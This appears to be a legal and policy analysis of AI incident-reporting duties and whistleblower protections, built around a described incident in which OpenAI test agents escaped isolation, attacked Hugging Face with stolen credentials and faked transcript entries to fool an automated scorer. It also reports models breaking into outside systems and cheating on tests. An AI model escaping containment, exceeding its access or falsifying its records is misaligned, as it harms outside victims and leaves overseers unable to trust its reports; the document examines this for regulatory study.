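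Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, all submissions are confidential. The codified section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts developers' reports from public-records requests but allows Cal OES or the attorney general to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year.

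This list of recipients doesn't include the victim of an incident, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim either. If the July intrusion was reportable, OpenAI could have met its duty by sending Cal OES a few sentences in confidence, and Hugging Face might still not know whose agents broke in.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

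- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

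Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's best hacking model, the developer would have nothing to report under the theft category until someone died or was injured. Even then, it would have to connect the harm to the theft. The catastrophe category is even less useful as a warning, since the state would presumably already know about a disaster that killed more than 50 people. Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to such events gives the government little information it wouldn't otherwise have.

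Legislators had a somewhat broader definition of the same term available in SB 53's chapter on employee protections (text on FindLaw). Under that definition, the theft of weights counts if it damages property, and the model doesn't have to be above the frontier threshold.

People often forget the deception category, the only one that might have applied to the July incident. The California State Assembly's background paper for a hearing on that incident, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omitted deception.

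### Applying the deception category to Hugging Face

The first issue is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the incident in July, public reports didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an AI safety organization, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another such organization. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their reasoning.

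The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they worked on falsifying them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

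Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries.

OpenAI could argue that the agents weren't deceiving their developer, because in every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. This argument seems weak, since a student who tricks a marking machine also cheats the school that uses it. A better argument is that the fakery was small in scale. Wijk and colleagues found only faked entries that were obvious experiments, and saw no agent use the technique extensively to achieve something else, though they couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler cases.

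Under the statute, the deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped from their isolated environment mostly by exploiting flaws in software, which isn't obviously deceptive. Using stolen credentials was deceptive, but it deceived Hugging Face rather than the developer. The faked transcripts fit the statute best, because a developer relies on transcripts to find out what its agents did.

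The definition also requires that the behavior take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." Here, "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to get around its controls. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software, and the agents' instructions said they had to use a particular vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which would be right if the statute excluded all evaluations. Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition is arguably met, and theirs is the better reading.

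The exclusion does make sense for other tests. Researchers might give a model the chance to switch off its own monitoring to see whether it will. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to file an incident report every time a model did so in a test.

Arnold and Llerena expect the last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to satisfy. Hacking ability makes an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models. An incident with no injuries is also far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

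The statute also doesn't give a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. At a legislative hearing in August, OpenAI's John Lindsay blamed an unusual combination of conditions: the agents' improvised communication channel, a highly persistent internal model, and tests with reduced safeguards. He said these conditions did not represent normal deployment. A lawyer could cite this testimony to argue that the incident showed no increase in the risk from OpenAI's products.

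But SB 53 also covers risks from a developer's internal work, and two of its three routes to catastrophe occurred on a small scale in July: an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading control. The incident showed that hundreds of agents could organize themselves against an outside company for days without their developer noticing, which is hard to dismiss as only an improvement in capability.

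With the August evidence, the incident probably meets the definition. In July, though, a competent lawyer could have told OpenAI in good faith that it had no duty to report.

### The hearing of 10 August

Two California State Assembly committees held the hearing, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) provides a transcript. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold."

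Snow didn't say which part of the definition was missing. He acknowledged that AI companies' recent disclosures had been voluntary. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and was still evaluating the law's thresholds. Bauer-Kahan replied that the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

Snow's answer is the best evidence of how the state interprets the law, but it isn't conclusive, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 and no court has ruled on the definition. Snow also spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings on the faked transcripts.

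The agency did not change its position after they did. A spokesperson told the news site Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. That limit is reasonable, since a state office for AI emergencies doesn't need reports of every stolen laptop. But in July a company's own models attacked an outsider, which is much closer to what worried legislators when they listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control in the bill's findings.

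Anthropic's incidents show the gap more clearly. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that after OpenAI's disclosure the company reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside contractor running the tests had left a connection open. Nobody was reported hurt, and Guru described no deception of Anthropic, so the deception category seems not to apply. One of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

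These cases are also good evidence that reporting is useful. Anthropic looked through its logs because OpenAI had published what happened.

### A trigger that takes an investigation to apply

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of SB 53's deception category is that a developer has no duty to report until it has established that a model was deceptive and how dangerous it is. Incident reports are supposed to help the government find out both.

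The July incident shows how much work that can take. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July, so if the 15 days started then, a report would have been due on 4 August. The independent investigators did not agree on terms with OpenAI until 29 July. They spent six days at the company, examined a message board with about 1.2 million entries, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to run AI agents that helped them read it. Their findings came out three weeks after 4 August.

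OpenAI had better access than they did and may have found the faked transcripts sooner. But the reporting deadline in SB 53 runs from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, not from when it has good reason to suspect one. A developer that is honestly unsure can therefore wait to report, and it has little reason to hurry its investigation.

Even if OpenAI had reported, the form would have left out most of what officials needed to know. Arnold and Llerena list questions about how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. An answer to the last question would have revealed the sighting in late May.

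### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill." The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mostly supports this claim.

The bill defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by any of four means:

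- A model autonomously does something other than at a user's request.
- Someone steals, misuses or accidentally releases the model's weights, or the weights escape.
- Technical or administrative controls critically fail.
- Someone uses the model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The July incident fits two of these categories, because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and the controls that should have kept them off the internet failed. Neither category requires deception or an injury, and the definition has no exception for evaluations.

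To be reportable under SB 1047, an incident also had to increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Wiener's "multiple pathways" all depend on this condition, and its wording is arguably worse than SB 53's. SB 1047 required the incident itself to increase the risk, whereas under SB 53 it's enough for a model's behavior to demonstrate increased risk. OpenAI could have argued that the attack merely revealed a danger that already existed, and that the danger fell once staff had fixed the flaws. A court would probably have rejected such a literal reading, because it would exclude most accidents that people can learn from.

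SB 1047's deadline would have made a bigger difference. Developers would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred, so they couldn't have waited for a full investigation.

This could have produced a warning before the attack. OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory tool offline on 5 July, according to LASST. If what its staff knew by then supported a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, a report would have been due by 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Their knowledge may well not have supported that belief, because the people handling the problem didn't understand its significance. A report filed on the deadline would also have given officials almost no time to act.

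Wiener is therefore probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the July attack, but it's much less clear that SB 1047 would have helped anyone prevent it.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report loss of control and the theft of a model even if nobody gets hurt. They would also require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security measures. Developers would have to report incidents involving deception, but an incident would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable.

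Some of these categories are still vague. "Unexpected" depends on what the developer expected, and it could claim to have expected almost anything. A narrower rule might require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a computer or network outside the environment its developer assigned to it. Staff could usually tell whether this had happened without deciding what the model intended or how likely a catastrophe was.

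The table compares this hypothetical containment rule with the two California bills.

| Event | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Containment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet against the rules, without affecting outsiders | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed; Cal OES says no | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
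| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Probably | No |

The last row shows why one simple rule isn't enough. A law would need separate rules for theft of weights and for a model that deceives its developer without leaving its assigned environment.

Unreleased models also need clearer coverage. SB 53's duty to report incidents already applies to internal use, but the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model partway through training might not have reached that number. This matters because agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, according to OpenAI's account as relayed by Wijk and colleagues.

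On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

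This definition fits the Hugging Face incident well but covers other dangers poorly. It apparently wouldn't include an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information, or one that helped design a pathogen. The quoted proposal also requires monitoring, which isn't the same as reporting the findings. Still, it would have required OpenAI to do the kind of monitoring that the company had left off in July.

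Arnold and Llerena also propose requiring immediate reports only for the most severe incidents. For others, a developer could send a brief notice and give a full account after dealing with the problem, or include the incident in a periodic report. The agency would be able to specify what reports must contain and to investigate serious events. Cal OES can currently write regulations under the reporting section only to recognize equivalent federal rules, so it can't change the form of reports or the definition of an incident on its own.

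### Volume, secrecy and the incentive not to look

A broader duty would bring in more reports, many of them about events that turn out not to matter, but the number might still be manageable. According to California, OpenAI has acknowledged roughly 80 incidents, and a small expert staff could read that many reports from each of the leading developers.

Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A rule that required a report on every attempt would produce thousands of similar reports, more than an agency could read, and could make the important ones hard to find. It would be better to require individual reports only when a model escapes containment, and to have developers summarize the failed attempts every few months.

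Deciding how much of a report to keep secret is harder. A detailed incident report may explain how to break into a system that nobody has repaired yet, and developers will write less if they expect competitors to read it. But if reports are confidential, other potential victims get no warning and outside experts can't check a company's account. Arnold and Llerena point out that public discussion of the Hugging Face attack helped people understand it. They suggest letting the government warn vulnerable companies and publish information where appropriate. In practice, the government might keep technical details secret until the flaw is fixed and then publish most of the report.

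The most worrying drawback of a reporting duty is that it can discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents will have less to report. Under a broad duty with heavy penalties, a cautious lawyer might have warned Anthropic that its review of 141,000 old logs could only create legal trouble.

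A monitoring requirement would help with this, so OpenAI's proposal is worth taking seriously despite its narrow definition. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a company must report what its risk assessments find but doesn't have to do any, it has a reason to skip them. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments and suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. Legislators could also reduce penalties for developers that find and report their own mistakes, though not so much that reporting becomes an easy way to excuse recklessness.

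### What aviation does

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

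The Federal Aviation Administration and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send it confidential accounts of near misses and mistakes. It has received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years.

People report so much partly because the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the information. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. By contrast, Cal OES can send an AI developer's report to other state agencies. The attorney general can also pass reports on, and is the official who sues developers.

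Some features of aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report often wouldn't conceal its identity. Aviation also offers leniency mainly to individuals who make honest mistakes, and it's less clear that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars deserves the same treatment.

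The mandatory part of aviation reporting would be easier to adapt. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, including in-flight fires and flight control failures, even if nobody is hurt. They don't have to decide whether an event demonstrated a materially increased risk of a crash.

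## Why most whistleblower law protects only reports of illegality

Warnings can also come from employees. In late May, an OpenAI employee who knew that an agent had reached the internet could in principle have told the state, whatever the company chose to do, but would have risked their job. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing employees for certain reports, called protected disclosures, and give employees a legal claim if they are punished for making one.

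Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that these laws burden companies very little, because a company only has to avoid retaliating. They expect insiders to be a key source of information about AI even if governments develop other sources. The Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, in an industry that regulators already watch closely. That is good evidence that insiders know things regulators don't. But the commission pays for useful tips, and a law that only protects people from retaliation gives them less reason to come forward.

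### What a dismissed employee has to prove

A typical retaliation claim has five parts, and the employee loses if any of them is missing:

1. The law covers this kind of worker.
2. The report was about something the law protects people for reporting.
3. The report went to a recipient the law recognises.
4. The employee had good enough grounds for believing it.
5. The employer punished the employee at least partly because of the report.

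The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing statute for AI, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The statute, as published on FindLaw, is broad on four of the five parts. It covers employees in general, and they may report to a government agency, a boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so a reasonable mistake doesn't defeat the claim. The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for people who test models for danger.

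For the fifth part, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can recover losses, attorney's fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

The obstacle is the second part, which requires the employee to reasonably suspect that someone has broken a statute or government regulation. Legislators last amended the section in 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026), and left this requirement in place.

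The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, protects reports of only certain kinds of illegality. The Labor Department's copy of the whistleblower provision, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, lists them: mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, violations of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, and violations of federal laws against defrauding shareholders. The provision applies mainly to publicly traded companies. Employees may report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, and those who win a retaliation case can get their jobs back, with back pay and interest.

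The Sarbanes-Oxley Act could protect an engineer at a publicly traded AI developer who reported that the company was hiding a danger from investors. But the protection would be for reporting the deception, so the engineer would not have it if the company had told investors about the danger.

One reason to require a violation is that protecting whistleblowers interferes with an employer's freedom to choose its staff, and the public's interest in enforcing the law is an accepted justification for that interference. The requirement also makes cases easier to judge, because a court doesn't have to decide how dangerous the conduct was if a legislature has already banned it.

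### An engineer with nothing illegal to report

Suppose staff at Alder, the invented company whose safety framework promises almost nothing, have chosen a score on a hacking test above which they consider a model dangerous, and a new model exceeds it. The testers estimate that someone who got around the model's safeguards could use it to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Managers keep the model in use, as the framework allows, and don't lie about it. An engineer who helped run the tests sends the results to the attorney general's office, and Alder fires the engineer a week later.

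The engineer can show four of the five parts of a claim under section 1102.5. The engineer was an employee, reported to a government agency and had test results to support the report, and the timing suggests that Alder acted because of the report. But Alder's lawyers will ask which law the engineer thought the company had broken. In *Love v. Motion Industries* (2004), a federal court applying the section required an employee to point to some legal foundation for the suspicion. SB 53 doesn't provide one, because it doesn't forbid using a dangerous model and the expected damage is far below $1 billion. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no negligence claim either. More evidence of danger wouldn't help the engineer, because the section doesn't protect reports of danger.

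A good lawyer would still look for a violation. The engineer might have reasonably believed that keeping the model in use was an "unfair" practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, where the meaning of "unfair" is unsettled. California courts also let employees sue if their dismissal violates a fundamental public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's supreme court allowed such a claim by an inspector at an aircraft-parts maker who had complained that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. But the court based the policy on federal aviation safety regulations, and no comparable regulations exist for testing AI models.

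Even if one of these arguments worked, the engineer would have had to predict that before sending the report. After the July incident, experienced lawyers disagreed for months about which laws OpenAI had broken. An employee in late May would have had to make the same judgment before the attack and with fewer facts. Bullock and Arnold compare the position to that of the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999. In 2005, the courts were still working out which services of that kind were legal.

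The engineer's protection also depends on what Alder has promised. If Alder's framework had committed the company to withdraw any model above the danger score, keeping the model in use would violate SB 53, and the engineer could report that violation. Employees therefore have more protection at companies that make stricter promises.

California's expert panel came close to recommending such a link more generally. Its draft report seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only if the conduct violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

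### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

AI employees raised this problem publicly in 2024, after a dispute about contracts. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* recounts. The promise covered even criticism based entirely on public facts, and those who refused to make it could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

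Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would change the paperwork.

These agreements could silence former employees, who had no job to lose. Legal protection against them is uneven. Employees cannot sign away their rights under Sarbanes-Oxley. Section 1102.5 bans any employer "rule, regulation, or policy" against protected reports, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that wording like this covers an agreement written for one employee. Even an unenforceable agreement can keep people quiet, because few want to test it in court.

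On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

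The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that banned criticism about risk, and to support open criticism that didn't reveal trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request went well beyond section 1102.5, which doesn't protect reports to the press even when they concern a crime.

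Even if a company met all four requests, the Alder engineer would have no claim under section 1102.5 and would have to rely on the company's promise. The letter was therefore right about California, but some older laws elsewhere protect people who report lawful dangers.

### Laws that already cover danger

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of law or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Its main limit is that it covers only some government employees, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains. It could protect a government scientist who tested Alder's model, but not the engineer at Alder.

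The leading case on what counts as a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter in 2003 that accidents had increased on a parkway that now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her. The Federal Circuit held that this statement was protected because it identified a harm already happening and gave a specific cause. Her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more in funding was not protected because it described no danger by itself.

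Even a good claim can take years to succeed. In January 2011, the board that hears federal employment cases ordered the department to reinstate Chambers, six and a half years after her dismissal.

New York used to require even more of whistleblowers than California does now. Frank Bordell, a health physicist at a General Electric nuclear laboratory, told the Department of Energy that as many as seven workers might have been exposed to enough radiation to require a report. The company suspended him three weeks later and then fired him. The New York Court of Appeals ruled against him in *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co.* (1996) because he conceded that General Electric had not broken any rule. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law required an actual violation that endangered the public, so his reasonable belief wasn't enough.

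New York legislators rewrote Labor Law § 740 in 2021. It now protects employees who report either a suspected violation or a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024) describes a hotel worker who had complained about open windows without safety bars and a blocked fire exit. The worker couldn't prove a violation, but an appeals court revived the claim by applying the new law retroactively.

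The current text, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, also covers former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, but an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, and cases where the supervisor already knows and won't act. Alder's managers knew about the test results and had decided to keep using the model, so an engineer in New York could probably rely on the second exception. Section 740 is especially important in New York because the state's RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own.

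New York and Illinois both have whistleblower laws that go beyond illegality, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state with such a law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Illinois law protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

The United Kingdom has protected reports of danger since its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 took effect. The Act added *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2022) to the country's main employment statute. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including past, present or likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The danger need not involve a violation or threaten a minimum number of people, so this is in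 some ways the broadest of these laws. It doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and it sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer.

British tribunals also expect a disclosure to contain facts. Niall Armes, a scientist who ran a diagnostics company, said he had been dismissed for warning that a testing device could be contaminated by earlier samples and give false results. In *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* (2020), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that six of his seven disclosures, as he had presented them, had no reasonable prospect of meeting the statutory definition. It gave him 28 days to apply to restate them. An engineer who writes only "I'm worried about this model" may therefore lack protection that attaching the test results would have provided.

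The word "likely" may also narrow protection. The Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures* describes an earlier ruling that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk. That case was about an employer's likely failure to meet a legal obligation, but a tribunal could read the health and safety wording the same way.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, but it defines a breach to include lawful acts that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules". Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If Alder sold its model in Europe, the engineer could argue that testing it for only an afternoon defeated the purpose of that duty, even if it satisfied the wording.

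The EU Whistleblower Directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. But a report about lawful conduct is protected only if the conduct defeats the purpose of a relevant rule, so the directive deals well with loopholes but rather badly with dangers that legislators haven't considered. For example, the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so an employee worried about an unreleased model might have no rule to rely on.

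### When an AI danger is specific enough

When a whistleblower reports a danger, the Federal Circuit considers how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. A report of a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not receive protection. This is a problem for employees of AI companies, because many of the risks they worry about are uncertain and have no precedent.

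Suppose a researcher has good evidence that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, far more than a shortage of officers on a parkway would cause. Yet the researcher could lose where Chambers won, because a court may find a 1% chance too speculative, however many people would die.

A court doesn't have to wait for an injury. The Federal Circuit cited with approval the case of a body-armor designer who had warned that real mines were much more powerful than the ones the armor was supposed to withstand. An AI tester could similarly compare what a model can do with what its safeguards can stop. New York's courts have also accepted some predictions of harm. In *Lawlor v Wymbs Inc* (2023), the state's Appellate Division thought it hardly speculative that ignoring COVID-19 precautions early in the pandemic endangered people.

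The events OpenAI's staff saw in late May are harder to classify. An employee could have reported that an agent had reached the internet against the rules, how it had done so, and that tests of hacking ability were continuing. Such a report would have been much more specific than a general fear that AI will escape human control. But nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face, and the board in federal cases has denied protection for an "ill-defined peril" involving no particular person, place or thing. The employee would have had a reasonable argument under a danger-based law, and a much better one than under section 1102.5, but might still have lost.

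### The employers' case for limits

Employers have good reasons to want limits on which disclosures the law protects. If it protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's engineer and obtain the competitor's most valuable research presented as a safety warning.

Employers also worry that ordinary disagreements will turn into claims about danger. AI companies pay safety staff to find problems, and some will oppose almost any release. If every objection counted as a protected disclosure, a company might hesitate to dismiss a bad employee who had once argued for another month of testing.

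This second worry is easy to exaggerate. An employer can still dismiss someone for an unrelated reason, although it may have to prove that reason. A vague objection would also fail the requirement of a specific danger. Excluding all policy disagreements, as employers might prefer, would exclude too much, because a decision to release a dangerous model is a policy decision. The Federal Circuit rejected a similar approach in the Chambers litigation, holding that a warning about safety can be protected even if it concerns a disputed policy.

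The worry about secrets is more serious, but restricting who may receive a report mostly addresses it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a government office or hotline that can handle sensitive information securely. Laws and bills written specifically for AI employees also tend to restrict the recipients. The drawback is that employees have no one else to report to if the office ignores them, which is why the Right to Warn signatories wanted to keep public disclosure as a last resort.

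Trade-secret law would need to change as well. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". An engineer in New York who gave a state agency confidential test results about a danger that broke no law could therefore have a good claim against their employer for firing them and still be sued over the documents.

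## Laws that protect employees who report lawful dangers

California's SB 53 lets some employees of frontier developers report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. Illinois copied its provisions in 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than either state's law. How much any of them would help the engineer at Alder depends mostly on how they define their terms.

### What SB 53 lets employees report

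SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Nobody knows yet how many people that covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also include only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may eventually decide, but until then some employees can't be sure whether they are protected.

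SB 53 protects covered employees who report that the developer has violated it. This adds little, since section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a violation of any law. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and this protection is new in California. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so they are still protected if they reasonably overestimate it.

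Under SB 53, an employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Cal OES isn't on the list, even though developers send their incident reports there. LawAI also notes that SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and that the term may not include members of Congress.

SB 53 bans gag terms more clearly than section 1102.5 does. The text on FindLaw forbids any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a protected report, and the word "contract" covers an agreement written for one person. SB 53 would have barred OpenAI from using its 2024 exit terms to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but not from using them against someone who criticised the company in a newspaper.

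The employee provisions don't mention trade secrets, so someone who wins a retaliation case could still face a federal trade-secret suit.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

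If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel in late May to report that an agent had reached the internet, the first update would have been due before the end of June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Somebody would have had to investigate the report and write a reply. The quarterly briefing might have come too late.

LawAI found that employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim if their identity comes out and the company retaliates. The company may easily identify the person if only a small team can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

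In court, SB 53 assigns the burden of proof as section 1102.5 does. For example, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she denies. If SB 53 applied and she showed that her objections had probably contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But SB 53 probably doesn't apply, because dangers to children from a chatbot rarely amount to a catastrophic risk.

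An employee who wins under SB 53 can recover attorney's fees. A judge can also grant temporary relief, which might include reinstatement, if the judge has reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would scare other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Temporary relief could be the law's most useful remedy, given that Teresa Chambers waited six and a half years to get her job back.

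Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law lacks proper remedies and a time limit for suing. LawAI thinks the remedies already in the Labor Code, including damages, apply. It is more concerned that the state's penalty is too small. The maximum is $10,000, which is at most 0.002% of a "large" developer's revenue. A suit over a senior engineer's lost pay and equity would cost the company much more.

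### The engineer's report under SB 53

The Alder engineer reported that someone who got around the new model's safeguards could use it to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. SB 53 doesn't protect that report. The damage is far below $1 billion, and an attack that a human directs doesn't fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however large the damage.

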